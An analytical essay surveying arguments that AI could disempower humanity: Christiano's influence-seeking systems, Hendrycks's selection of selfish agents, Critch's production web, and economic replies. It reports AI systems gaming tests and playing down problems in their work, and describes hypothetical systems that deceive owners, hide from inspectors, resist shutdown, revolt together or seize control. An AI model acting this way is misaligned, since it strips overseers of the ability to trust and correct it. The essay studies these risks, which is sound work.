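Hanson's objection mostly doesn't apply to Christiano's clarified argument, because AI systems could earn modest rents and still end up with most of the influence. Economic models of agency may help estimate those rents, but they don't predict what the systems would do with the money. As Carlier and Davidson put it, if an employee spends her wages on a gun and shoots her employer, that is terrible for the employer, but it isn't an agency rent. They also found only two papers in which the client reasons less well than the agent. Some researchers are more hopeful about the economic approach. *Multi-Agent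 Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists already have concepts for AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals.

### How influence-seeking systems spread

Part II is about how developers find AI systems that perform well. During training, they search over a vast number of "policies", or ways of responding to situations, and keep those that score well. Christiano gives the example of a policy whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible in the very long run. A capable enough policy could work out that scoring well now will get it more paperclips later. It would then perform as well as a policy whose goal was the task itself, so training might select either one.

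Influence-seeking systems would be hard to remove once people relied on them. If a company gives more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain responsibility. Christiano calls attempts to detect and suppress influence-seeking "immune systems" and says they work only while the suppressor has some advantage in knowledge or understanding over the influence-seeker. When AI systems can outthink people, people will have to automate the immune system too, and the automated version might itself become influence-seeking.

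At first, these systems would mostly be useful, for example by making money for their owners or giving sensible policy advice so that people consulted them more. Now and then one would fail badly, perhaps an automated company that took its customers' money and disappeared. People might respond well to each small failure and so never experience one big enough to prompt a serious effort to address the problem.

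Christiano describes two main ways this could end. In the first, society comes to depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Before that point, a system that misbehaves will probably lose its position, but afterwards it may gain more from a breakdown than from continuing to cooperate. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then causes a few failures, which push other systems into conditions they did not encounter in training, and the failures cascade.

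In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano compares this to a revolt or coup. Each system behaves well while it expects the others to stop it, but may join a revolt if it expects them to join. The systems could therefore be peaceful for years and then quickly turn on people without having changed their goals.

The other ending involves no obvious disaster. Armies, police forces and ministries become more automated, until a general gives an order and nothing happens. The general tries to organise a response, but the response also depends on systems that do not carry out orders.

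Part II also helps explain why the losses in Part I might be permanent. Ngo asked why people couldn't keep working on alignment and replace the bad systems with better ones. Christiano answered that they might run out of time, because serious investment might begin only five to ten years before AI started to cause explosive growth. After that, they might try to replace the systems and fail, or everything might look fine to them because they could no longer perceive or affect what was really happening. He has since written that misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem in Part I would become permanent. Without it, Part I describes a badly governed society that could still recover.

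### What Christiano means by "influence"

The journalist Dylan Matthews took Christiano's "influence" to mean persuasion, as it often does in everyday English. In a summary for Vox, he wrote that machine learning would probably produce programs that are very good at influencing people, much as a start-up founder influences investors.

Carl Shulman corrected this in the comments on *What failure looks like*. In Christiano's argument, Shulman wrote, systems that tend to increase their power and numbers will spread if people produce them and don't weed them out. Living things tend to survive and reproduce for the same reason. Christiano agreed that Vox had made a mistake and said that his word "influence" had probably encouraged it. He had preferred "influence" to "power" because it was more specific and less likely to start a debate about what power is. He counts control of the military as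 a central example of influence.

Persuasion is one way for an AI system to gain influence over outcomes, and the main way in the story of the investors. But a system could also gain influence without changing anyone's mind, by earning money, running a power grid or commanding drones.

Shulman also complained that Christiano's wording made the outcome sound too gentle. Readers could think that robot armies never seize control of the world, when the story implies that AI systems would end up controlling military force and could use it to take what people own. Christiano agreed that he had not made the end state clear and that his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He still thought things would go wrong before robots could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to lose than in a clean war. In Part I, he didn't expect AI systems to kill people in the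 short term, because developers could probably train them not to. But he thought a robot takeover could follow perhaps a year or so after that stage, and he admitted that this made his image of people spreading through the stars with slowly fading influence misleading.

This structural argument ends in something like a takeover. Unlike in the usual takeover story, competition and trial and error put many AI systems in a position to seize power, and no single system has to plan it from the start.

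### A world where everyone keeps their job

*What failure looks like* never mentions wages or unemployment. Suppose that firms and states still needed everyone's work and paid well for it, but AI systems advised investors, wrote laws and ran the army's equipment. Investors could still be fooled, and generals could still find that nobody carries out their orders. Both parts of the argument would still hold, whereas the gradual disempowerment argument would lose its main cause.

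The quiet ending requires AI to have replaced people in a few crucial roles, because a general with enough human soldiers could turn to them if the machines stopped obeying. But it doesn't require people to be unneeded in general. For example, a hospital that depends on both its nurses and its software is in trouble if either stops working.

If people kept control, they could dismiss the dishonest advisers and shut down the influence-seeking systems, and neither part of Christiano's argument would end in catastrophe. Catastrophe would also be avoided if humanity kept most of its influence over the long-term future, because Christiano concludes that people lose that influence.

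Control and influence mean slightly different things in Christiano's argument. Investors, ministers and generals lose control of particular things they could once direct and correct. Humans as a whole lose influence, going from practically all the influence over where society was heading, even when they disagreed about it, to a small share. It is odd to say that humanity loses control in quite the same way, because it never had a plan or a central authority.

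A guarantee of comfortable lives for everyone would rule out the violent ending, but people could still lose nearly all their influence under Part I or in the quiet version of Part II. Welfare therefore mainly affects how bad the outcome is. Carlier and Davidson weren't sure why people should care about their share of influence and not just the total. They suggested that because resources are finite, a smaller share eventually means a smaller total.

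### Would influence-seeking arise by default?

Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. He worries because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is much more specific. He is partly reassured because training changes a successful policy a little at a time rather than picking one at random, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. But unless it understood the intended goal perfectly by then, a little more influence-seeking might improve its score as much as a slightly better understanding of the goal.

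Christiano concludes that influence-seeking is very plausible by default. He thinks it is possible, though less likely, that developers would get it almost every time even if they tried hard to avoid it.

Ngo is more optimistic about what systems will learn. He argues that they would be bad at fooling people for much of their training, so following instructions would be a natural goal for them to learn, and he expects that goal to persist. Christiano replied that a system could equally well learn to do whatever the person giving instructions would rate highly. The two goals produce the same behaviour until the system gets a chance to fool someone. Kulveit suggested that influence-seeking may take more computation than just doing the task, so developers could discourage it by rewarding systems that use less computation.

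Ngo argued that even if many systems sought influence, they might not rebel together, because the most influential ones would have the most to lose from a collapse and would therefore police the others. He compared them to world leaders, who could cause chaos by all launching coups on the same day but have no good way to coordinate. The researcher Wei Dai replied that something similar happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without especially strong coordination. Ngo thought the risk would depend on whether each system had about as much power as a company or a country, since a group of companies would find it much harder to bring about a catastrophe that others opposed.

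Ngo later reread the post and lowered his confidence in the scenario because it was so vague. The scenario doesn't specify, for example, whether AI systems must control armies before a failure becomes irreversible, or how well they would have to cooperate. This vagueness seriously weakens the argument for a correlated failure, which has to be too large for people to reverse. It matters much less for the simpler claim that training can favour influence-seeking.

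In his talk, Christiano put the plausibility of outcomes like these at "tens of percent" and called his conclusions somewhat speculative. He also said that if the problems were real, researchers would probably get clear experimental evidence beforehand.

### Fitness-seeking models

Some evidence has since come from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, whose *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) says that current AI systems routinely do things their developers didn't intend in order to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into their code or playing down problems with their work. Redwood thinks this behaviour increasingly resembles "fitness-seeking", a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations.

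An earlier essay, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, distinguishes these systems from "schemers", which try to do well in training so that they can pursue some other goal later. Christiano's paperclip policy is a schemer. It has to reason that a good score will help it reach its other goal, and Redwood argues that training might remove this extra reasoning because it never improves the score. The system would then want only to score well. Confusingly, Redwood uses "influence-seeker" for a fitness-seeker that wants developers to choose it to do their work, which is a much narrower aim than gaining power over society.

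If fitness-seekers turn out to be more common than schemers, a correlated failure looks less likely, at least at first. Many fitness-seekers would be satisfied with a high score, which people could provide with almost no resources. A system that cares only about its score on its current task also has little reason to help other systems rebel. And it may misbehave openly, because it doesn't care whether somebody catches it next month.

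But fitness-seeking matches Part I very well. "With pure fitness-seekers, you get exactly what you measure," Redwood writes. It compares their output to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with little behind it. The danger is greatest in work that is hard to check, including AI safety research. Research that makes AI more capable is easier to check because developers can run experiments and use benchmarks. Fitness-seekers might therefore speed up AI development much more than safety research.

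Redwood also describes how fitness-seekers could become dangerous themselves. If they are easy to satisfy, someone who wanted power could bribe them to help by promising high scores. Their motives might change during use. A sufficiently capable system might take control because that was the surest way to protect its score. These are predictions, and Redwood calls its analysis speculative. The observed cheating is good evidence that training can reward looking successful over doing what people meant, but it isn't evidence that AI systems are accumulating power outside their tasks, which Part II's argument requires.

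Competition could push developers towards the systems Christiano fears. A company that notices its model cheating can release it anyway, train it not to show the warning signs, or fall behind its rivals while it looks for a proper solution. Training against the warning signs would reduce the number of incidents the company sees, but the model might have become honest or might cheat only when nobody will find out. Christiano said in his talk that it was unclear which would happen.

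## Competition and natural selection among AI systems

Christiano's influence-seeking argument is mostly about what a developer finds while training a system. Hendrycks considers what happens when companies and armies have to choose which of many finished systems to keep, copy and imitate. He argues that these choices amount to natural selection, which tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that humanity could lose control of its future if the selfish systems are also more intelligent than people.

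### From competition to selfish systems

Natural selection needs variation, and Hendrycks expects many different AI systems because buyers will want them for different tasks, such as planning a country's defence or selling shoes. He contrasts this with a fictional lab, OpenMind, that discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it cheaply enough to discourage competitors. If its researchers were all trustworthy, their good intentions would shape nearly every AI system in the world. Hendrycks thinks this scenario is highly improbable.

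Natural selection also requires new systems to resemble earlier ones. They do, whether developers modify an existing model or train one from scratch, because developers reuse designs and data that worked before. Rivals who imitate a successful product also pass on its traits. For example, after Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers, Microsoft replaced it with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

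Finally, natural selection requires that some systems spread more than others. Hendrycks describes the systems that spread more as fitter. Accuracy and low cost make a system fitter, but traits that nobody would choose might do so too, such as seeming more useful than it is or being hard to switch off. For example, if a firm has to drop one of two AI systems, it will probably keep the one that already runs its payroll and answers its customers.

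Little of this is controversial, and Hendrycks says much the same about car designs and musical genres. His claim that competition weakens safety measures is more contentious. He points out that Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules people could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself and could master other games as well, but it was much harder to understand. This history shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that they will accept selfish systems. They might also have been more careful if opaque systems had driven customers away.

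*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives some better evidence about developers. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, but in 2019 it adopted a "capped-profit" structure because it needed money to keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-focused employees left and founded Anthropic, which later decided it had to sell products too. Competition evidently changed what these people did, although many of them cared about safety.

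### The conditions for natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions of variation, retention and differential fitness in 1970. Hendrycks also gives a more precise version, which he takes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In a population with separate generations, natural selection will change a trait if:

- individuals differ in the trait;
- the trait is correlated with how much information individuals leave to the next generation, partly because the trait causes them to leave more or less;
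- the next generation retains the differences, and nothing about how new individuals develop pushes the trait in a particular direction.

The causal requirement rules out coincidences. If the best AI agents all happened to have blue logos, blue logos would spread without being selected for.

The Price equation describes how fast a trait spreads. When copies are exact, the trait's average value changes from one generation to the next by Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*. Here *z* is an individual's value for the trait, *w* is that individual's fitness, and *w̄* is the average fitness. Cov is the covariance, which measures how closely fitness and the trait vary together.

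Hendrycks compares AI agents that follow the rule "never break the law" with agents that follow the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". Suppose 10% of the agents in an industry follow the looser rule. They nearly always obey the law but occasionally find a profitable violation that nobody will notice. Other firms see the profits, so they make 1.1 copies of each loose agent for every copy of a strict one.

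If we set *z* to 1 for loose agents and 0 for strict ones, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 and the average fitness is 1.01. The loose agents' share therefore rises by about 0.9 percentage points in the first round of copying. They make up more than half of all agents after 24 rounds and more than 90% after 47. If firms update their agents every month, 47 rounds take about four years.

Managers can unintentionally adopt an agent that breaks the law if they notice that a competitor is doing well and ask for the same software. They may never find out why it works better.

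I made these numbers up, and the pace depends heavily on them. With a 1% advantage, loose agents would need 221 rounds to become the majority. Hendrycks accepts that the strength of selection is uncertain, but he expects it to be strong if AI systems adapt quickly and vary a lot, or if companies and countries compete fiercely.

### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks calls an animal or AI system "selfish", in a technical sense, if it spreads its own information, whether or not it intends to. Male lions, for example, know nothing about genes, but they often kill cubs fathered by other males and so have more cubs of their own. The individual doesn't have to benefit either. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual, but Hendrycks also calls her a selfish carrier of information because she helps to spread the genetic information she shares with the queen and her siblings.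 He likewise counts AI systems as selfish if they help one another but not people.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes selfish traits as ones that "expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans". One of its examples is an AI system that automates a task and leaves many people jobless, even if it has no concept of a human. Another is a system so charming that people protest when someone tries to delete it.

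Suppose a theatre replaced Marta, its bookkeeper, with an AI system. By this standard, the system behaved selfishly. Marta has lost economic relevance, and she has lost some influence over the theatre if the manager used to listen when she said it couldn't afford an opera. But it doesn't follow that she has less influence over her government, let alone over the future of civilisation. If Hendrycks and colleagues mean influence over society, their example treats lost economic relevance as lost influence by definition. To show that one leads to the other, they would need the central claim of the gradual disempowerment argument, that people lose their say in society when nobody needs their work.

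The example also doesn't fit the technical sense well. Automation helps the accounting system spread, but it doesn't clearly stop Marta from spreading her own information. She might use her free time to raise children or teach other people to play the cello.

A broad definition of selfishness makes Hendrycks's argument easier to prove but less alarming. Firms favour systems that do people's jobs more cheaply, so if that counts as selfish, selection favours selfishness. But it doesn't follow that these systems will lie or seize resources. Hendrycks says in an appendix that selfishness doesn't necessarily involve colluding, seeking power or trying to survive. The lawbreaking agents are a better reason to worry, because they succeed by hiding what they do.

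### Losing control and coming to harm

Hendrycks describes how selection and the loss of control could reinforce each other. People check an AI system's work carefully at first, but after a year without mistakes they stop. Systems that are hard to switch off remain in use. Eventually AI systems develop the next generation, and people have less and less say over what it is like.

This supports Hendrycks's stated conclusion, that humanity could lose control of its future. To show that people would also become worse off or die, he needs another premise, that AI systems would be indifferent to people. He compares us to gorillas. Most people have nothing against gorillas, but gorillas are at risk of extinction because their needs conflict with our goals.

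Hendrycks defends this premise by arguing that the reasons living things help one another wouldn't lead AI systems to help us. Reciprocity is worthwhile only while the other side has something to offer. A gene for helping relatives can spread if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely related they are, exceeds the loss to the helper, but AI systems aren't our relatives. Hendrycks notes that we are much more closely related to cows, and that we wouldn't want AI systems to treat us as we treat cows. He also doubts that morality would protect us, since an AI system that wanted to maximise pleasure might decide to replace us with digital minds that needed less space and energy.

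These are good reasons to think that evolution wouldn't make AI systems care about us. But developers can train them to care, and people protect pandas without expecting anything in return. So the premise that AI systems would be indifferent to us depends on whether selection would undo that training.

If AI systems still needed people's work, they would have a reason to keep people alive and cooperative. But agents with loose constraints could still outcompete those with strict ones, and people could lose control of systems that needed them, just as enslaved workers had little control over slaveholders. Hendrycks's conclusion about control therefore doesn't depend on people becoming economically irrelevant, but his case for expecting harm partly does.

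His conclusion would fail if people kept control over which systems spread, but influence alone wouldn't be enough to prevent the outcome. In the lawbreaking example, managers have the wayward kind of influence that Pettit describes. Each manager influences which agents spread, but together they fill the industry with agents that few of them would have chosen.

Guaranteeing people's welfare wouldn't preserve their control either. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that even if unemployed people were well provided for, they might hand over one task after another to AI until they no longer understood how civilisation worked. They call this "enfeeblement", which is close to what Bales calls incapacitation, and say that such people would not be flourishing. One of their reasons is that people would have little incentive to learn anything. That seems too strong, because people kept studying chess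 after Deep Blue won and many play the cello for pleasure, although hardly anyone learns skills such as running a power grid for that reason.

### Is AI development more like breeding?

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding.

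Boudry and Friederich think that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of "natural selection". He shows that AI development satisfies Lewontin's minimal conditions, which also cover breeding. He then predicts selfishness, which is typical of blind selection, where nobody chooses what survives. They add that AI evolution is also unusual because developers make large, planned changes instead of small random ones and borrow ideas from many competitors at once.

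Hendrycks anticipated this objection. He argues that the people who nominally choose between AI systems have little real choice, because they must pick whatever keeps them competitive. If a company picks a system to beat its competitors, he sees little point in calling the choice "artificial" selection.

I think the objection defeats a general inference from natural selection to selfishness, but not the lawbreaking example. A farmer who judges sheepdogs only by how many sheep are in the pen at night will unintentionally breed dogs that bite if biting brings in more sheep. Firms are in a similar position when they can see an agent's profits but not its methods. Customers will usually drop an AI system they know is harming them, but they have less reason to drop one that harms somebody else.

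Boudry and Friederich also consider the objection that AI systems could hide their selfishness from the people selecting them. They reply that a system would already have to be selfish to want to hide it, so the argument may be circular. They also know of no compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it.

Their reply works against the scenario where AI systems scheme to protect themselves, but concealment can also spread without that motive. Inspectors remove only the systems they catch, which may leave some that just happen to look honest. As with Christiano's "immune systems", the outcome depends on whether inspectors can stay ahead of the concealment.

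Boudry and Friederich don't think that breeding makes AI safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army might deliberately select the most lethal AI systems. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they went "feral", meaning that they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for money and computing power.

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry drew a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They are more worried than Boudry and Friederich. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, they argue that any imperfect attempt to control how AI systems reproduce will select for traits that help the systems escape control, much as antibiotics can kill vulnerable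 bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. But an escaped system can found a new population only if it can get computing power without anyone's help.

Boudry answered in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. That is reasonable, but it might stop being reassuring if AI systems come to design their successors. Boudry and Friederich expect intelligent systems to do this with foresight, so selection still wouldn't be blind. But a system could plan its successors carefully and still not plan them for our benefit. The NESS (2026), a science blog, also points out a limit of the breeding analogy, since people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves.

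### Changing which systems spread

An agent's fitness depends on its surroundings, so laws and agreements can change how fit it is. Higher fines would help in the lawbreaking example, but less than we might expect, because a loose agent breaks the law only when it expects to gain. As fines rise, it breaks the law less often and its advantage over strict agents shrinks towards zero, but it never does worse than they do unless it misjudges the risks.

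To reverse the trend, regulators would have to make it a disadvantage to use a loose agent at all, for instance by inspecting agents' instructions. If inspectors found and removed 15% of the loose agents in each round, a loose agent would leave an average of 0.935 copies for every copy a strict agent left. The loose agents' share would then fall from 10% to just over 5% in ten rounds. Inspection wouldn't work if firms could hide the rule, or if agents learned to break the law without being instructed to.

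Aviation shows that competition and safety can go together. Hendrycks notes that American regulators approve aircraft designs before airlines can use them, and that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% over 20 years. Boudry and Friederich also use aviation to argue that fierce market competition needn't have the results that blind selection tends to have. But Hendrycks and colleagues describe how Boeing, under pressure from Airbus, rushed out an aircraft with inadequate testing and pilot training, and two crashes killed 346 people. Aviation is also easier to regulate than AI agents are, because everyone notices plane crashes.

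Hendrycks also suggests that many AI systems might band together against any that tried to seize power, as people sometimes do against a would-be dictator. He warns that this would fail if one system were stronger than all the rest combined, and that the cooperating systems might collude against humans.

Hendrycks mainly recommends that companies and countries cooperate so closely that they no longer feel forced to compete. He and his colleagues suggest a single international project to develop advanced AI, modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN. Hendrycks expects natural selection to favour selfish systems only if the competition continues.

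### Critch's production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) imagines software that can do managers' jobs. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction and utilities, trade more and more with one another and with robotic factories, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone else. Their human workers leave with very generous retirement packages. A country that regulates AI strictly may also lose business to one that doesn't, as happens in one version of the story.

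The companies sell people plenty of goods at very low prices. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, because the companies have stopped using ordinary banks. Cases against them are also hard to win, since the test in competition law is whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are doing well. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them.

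Eventually everyone realises that the companies' objectives don't include keeping humans alive. By then the factories are well defended, and people rely on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to appease anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humanity dies out.

Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves and keep the companies as customers. The ending stays the same because the pressure to produce more remains. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, where anyone can lead the way and the others keep going if one wanders off. In the same way, shutting down or fixing one company wouldn't stop the production web. Critch has since used the term "industrial dehumanisation" for this kind of process.

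In the main version, each company tries to maximise production in its industry. No AI system has to plot against people, value its own survival or otherwise be selfish in the ordinary sense. The companies would still count as selfish under the broad definition in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, because their influence grows at people's expense.

In Critch's story, the harm is that people die. The production web could hardly destroy the air people breathe if it still depended on human workers, so his argument relies on people losing economic relevance much more than Hendrycks's does. It also relies on people losing control, because otherwise they could shut the web down or change what it produced. If everyone's survival were guaranteed, the web could still escape human control, but Critch's catastrophe wouldn't happen.

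The companies' owners also need oxygen, so it is not obvious why they would let things go so far. If their AI systems did what they wanted, the systems would warn them, and the owners would have an excellent reason to agree on limits. Critch's explanation is competition, but competition may be too weak to explain everything. If one company reinvests all its returns and grows 10,000-fold, a company that spends 1% of its returns on keeping people alive and reinvests the rest would grow by a factor of 10,000^0.99, or about 9,100, over the same period, ending up only 9% smaller.

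Competition explains pollution better, because a company that stops damaging the atmosphere pays the whole cost itself while everyone shares the benefit. Even owners who care about the future may wait for others to act first. Governments can solve this by making every company stop at once, so Critch's story depends on governments acting too late. In the version where banks adapt, some people ask their governments to shut the production web down, but the governments find that this would mean fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone whose survival depends on them.

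## What evidence of rising living standards can refute

Sceptics often answer structural arguments by saying that people have grown richer through past automation, or would grow richer alongside AI. This doesn't obviously contradict those arguments. In Critch's story, household spending could keep rising until shortly before the companies use up the oxygen.

### Three versions of the reply

The most familiar version of this argument is historical. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett describes it as the view of most economists. Over the last two centuries, average wages rose, living standards improved and high unemployment never became a lasting problem, despite long-standing fears that machines would cause mass unemployment and lower pay. The economist David Friedman points out that farming fell from about half the labour force to just over 1% in a little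 more than a century, with no apparent effect on overall employment. He adds that lower pay need not mean a lower standard of living. Someone whose new job pays half as much can buy twice as much as before if prices have fallen by three-quarters.

Another version of the argument is that people will lose power relative to AI systems but can still gain in absolute terms. Barnett argued this in a discussion of the gradual disempowerment paper, comparing humanity to the aristocrats who lost influence during the Industrial Revolution.

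The remaining version is about where people's income would come from. Barnett writes that people could live comfortably on investments, government welfare and charity even if their wages collapsed. Friedman likewise says that if machines did everything, income would come from owning capital, raw materials and land, and governments might redistribute some of it.

Barnett shouldn't be counted as a supporter of the historical version. He guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence level, the minimum a person needs to stay alive, within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. He is broadly optimistic about how well people will live, but this optimism depends on ownership and transfers. He also warns that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution and might then be unable to earn a living.

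Tyler Cowen, another economist who seems calm about AI, makes different points, about employment and the speed of adoption. He said in a talk, which Fortune (2026) reported, that AI "will not bring mass unemployment" but will change most jobs. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he argues that less productive sectors tend to become a larger part of an economy over time, and he expects many of them, especially those that governments run or subsidise, to be slow to adopt AI. If he is right, people will stay economically relevant for longer. That would weaken the gradual disempowerment argument more than any statistic about living standards, because the main cause of disempowerment in that argument is people losing their economic relevance.

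Robin Hanson comes closer to a living-standards reply when he argues that people could lose more to their AI agents and still be better off. But he isn't an optimist in general. Kulveit and colleagues cite him for describing an economy of uploaded human minds in which ordinary people are too slow to compete, and for warning that "cultural drift" could eventually do catastrophic harm to human well-being.

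### How wages could fall while output grows

Barnett defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as technology that can replace human workers in every task, including tasks that don't exist yet. To explain what this might do to wages, he uses a standard economic model, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ

In the equation Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ, Y is output, A is technology, L is labour, and K is capital, such as factories and roads. The exponents a and b are positive and add up to at most 1. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is a·A·Lᵃ⁻¹·Kᵇ. Since a is less than 1, adding workers lowers the wage unless capital or technology also grows.

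Barnett treats AGI systems as additional workers. Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, and AGI increases the workforce tenfold before anyone has built more factories. Output almost quadruples, but wages fall by 60%. Human workers' share of output falls from 60% to 6%, and the owners of the AGI systems and the factories get the rest.

Building more factories helps, but some things, such as land, can't be built. If we could copy the whole Earth, including every worker, machine and field, output would double and wages would stay the same. But if the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital alone would raise output about 500-fold and halve wages, unless technology improved enough to make up the difference.

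Barnett thinks AGI could speed up innovation so much that wages keep rising for many years. But he doesn't think this can last, because technology has physical limits. Even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, scarce land and energy would push wages down towards the cost of running an AGI system, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person.

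Some economists reply that people would still have a comparative advantage in something. Even if AI were better at every task, people could specialise in the tasks where their disadvantage was smallest, and both sides would gain from trade. Barnett accepts this but points out that it doesn't guarantee a living wage. If an AI system can do an hour of Marta's bookkeeping for a cent, she can still find work by charging less than a cent an hour.

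The model's weakest point may be its treatment of AI as labour. Economists count power looms as capital even though they replaced weavers, and in Barnett's formula more capital raises wages. But the looms still needed people to run them, and displaced weavers could look for work that no machine could do. Whether AI acts like more capital or more labour depends on how much work is left that machines can't do, so the disagreement is mostly about how complete automation will be.

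Economists have long known that new technology can hurt workers even when it increases output. Friedman quotes a chapter that David Ricardo added to a later edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* to correct what he had come to see as a mistake. Ricardo imagined employing a hundred men on his farm and finding that he could get more produce by giving the food of fifty of them to horses. He would make the change, and unless the extra income let him keep employing those men too, they would be worse off. Ricardo still didn't want to discourage machinery, partly because he thought such discoveries usually came gradually.

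Friedman explains why going back to making things for one another in the old way wouldn't rescue everyone. A group that owned land, tools and raw materials could do it, but people who owned only their labour would have to outbid the machines' owners for those things. Here the historical version of the argument has to draw on the ownership version.

### Aristocrats who lost power without becoming poor

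Barnett says that groups have often lost relative power because of economic growth and technological progress. He gives two reasons why people don't generally regret the decline of the aristocracy. One is that individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off, since industrialists could grow rich without taking anything from them. The other is that most people weren't aristocrats, and industrialisation made most of them better off.

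He thinks both reasons could apply to AI. AI systems with their own goals might come to hold most of the power and still trade with people, to the benefit of both. People would have land, businesses and investments to offer, and the law would protect their property as it now protects a retiree's savings. AI systems might also matter morally, and if they do, a future where they flourish could be good even if people had much less power.

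Only the point about individual aristocrats concerns human living standards. If AI systems matter morally, their flourishing might count in favour of a future in which people became poorer. Evidence about human incomes can't show whether AI systems matter morally.

Millidge uses the same history to warn that owning capital won't save us, and so does Duvenaud in his interview with Wiblin. Their conclusions conflict with Barnett's less than they seem to, because his is about welfare, while theirs are about power and people's share of new wealth.

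In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Millidge notes that the countries where aristocrats have kept the most control tend to be poor ones that never fully industrialised. This might even help Barnett, because it suggests that aristocrats may have given up a good deal of wealth to hold on to their power. But the lack of industry may instead have kept landowners powerful.

The aristocrats show that a group can lose relative power without becoming poorer, but not that this usually happens. Kulveit and colleagues offer a different comparison, with the Indigenous peoples of North America. Many Indigenous artists now have better tools and larger audiences than their ancestors did, and the tribes have stronger ties with one another, but their cultures are marginal within modern states. Recent decades therefore fit Barnett's pattern quite well, but over a longer period Indigenous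 peoples lost most of their land and a great many lives as settlers gained power.

The settlers wanted the land and mostly had little use for the labour of the people living on it. English industrialists married into landed families and relied on the same property laws. Whether humanity would resemble the people living on the settlers' land or the landed families depends on what AI systems, or the people who own them, would want from everyone else.

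### The same figures in three worlds

Suppose a country's population stays constant and its people at first consume its entire output of 100. Years later, AI has raised output to 1,000 and people consume 150. They are 50% richer on average, but their share of output has fallen from 100% to 15%. The other 850 goes to things like factories, data centres and spacecraft.

In one possible world, people own the AI companies and decide what to do with the 850. They build telescopes and clean up the oceans, and they stop building telescopes when they no longer want them. Nobody needs their labour, but they have plenty of influence and a good deal of control. Their 15% share is the amount they choose to spend on themselves.

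In a second world, people own the same companies on paper, but their AI advisers mislead them, as in Christiano's story about the investors. People read reports about telescopes and clean oceans while the advisers spend most of the 850 on computing power. If people asked for hospitals instead of telescopes, only the reports would change.

In a third scenario, AI-run companies own nearly everything, and a government agency gives people stipends totaling 150. People's spending still affects which foods and films the companies make for them. But people have no say over the other 850, and the agency can cut the stipends at any time.

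Marta could have the same flat, the same cello and the same monthly spending money in any of these three worlds. A sceptic who pointed to her 50% gain would be right about the gain in all three, so it wouldn't show who was in charge.

The fall to 15% isn't a reliable sign of disempowerment either, because people in the first world are still in charge. To tell whether a shrinking human share of spending means people have lost influence, we would also have to know who decides how to use the rest.

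Rising consumption is still some evidence that things are going well. Suppose there is also a fourth world, in which output rises to 1,000 but people's consumption falls to 50, and we start out thinking all four worlds are equally likely. If we learn that consumption has risen to 150, we can rule out the fourth world, and the chance that people direct their own assets rises from 25% to 33%. But we still can't tell which of the other three worlds we live in, because the figures are the same in each.

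The 50% increase is also only an average. In a population of 100, ten people could consume 7.8 each while the other ninety consumed 0.8 each. Total consumption would still be 150, but those ninety would each consume a fifth less than when everyone consumed 1. Data on median consumption, or on the poorest tenth, would show this drop.

### What each version denies

The table shows whether each version, if true, would deny the cause, the loss or the harm in each argument.

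| Argument | Past automation made people richer | People can lose relative power and still gain | Ownership or transfers can replace wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | The cause, if AI leaves people as useful as earlier machines did; otherwise none | The harm to welfare, but not the loss of influence or potential | The harm of poverty; also the loss, if people really direct what they own |
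| Influence-seeking | None: Christiano also expects people to get richer at first | The harm to welfare, if AI systems never turn to theft or force | The harm of poverty; not the loss, if advisers can mislead owners |
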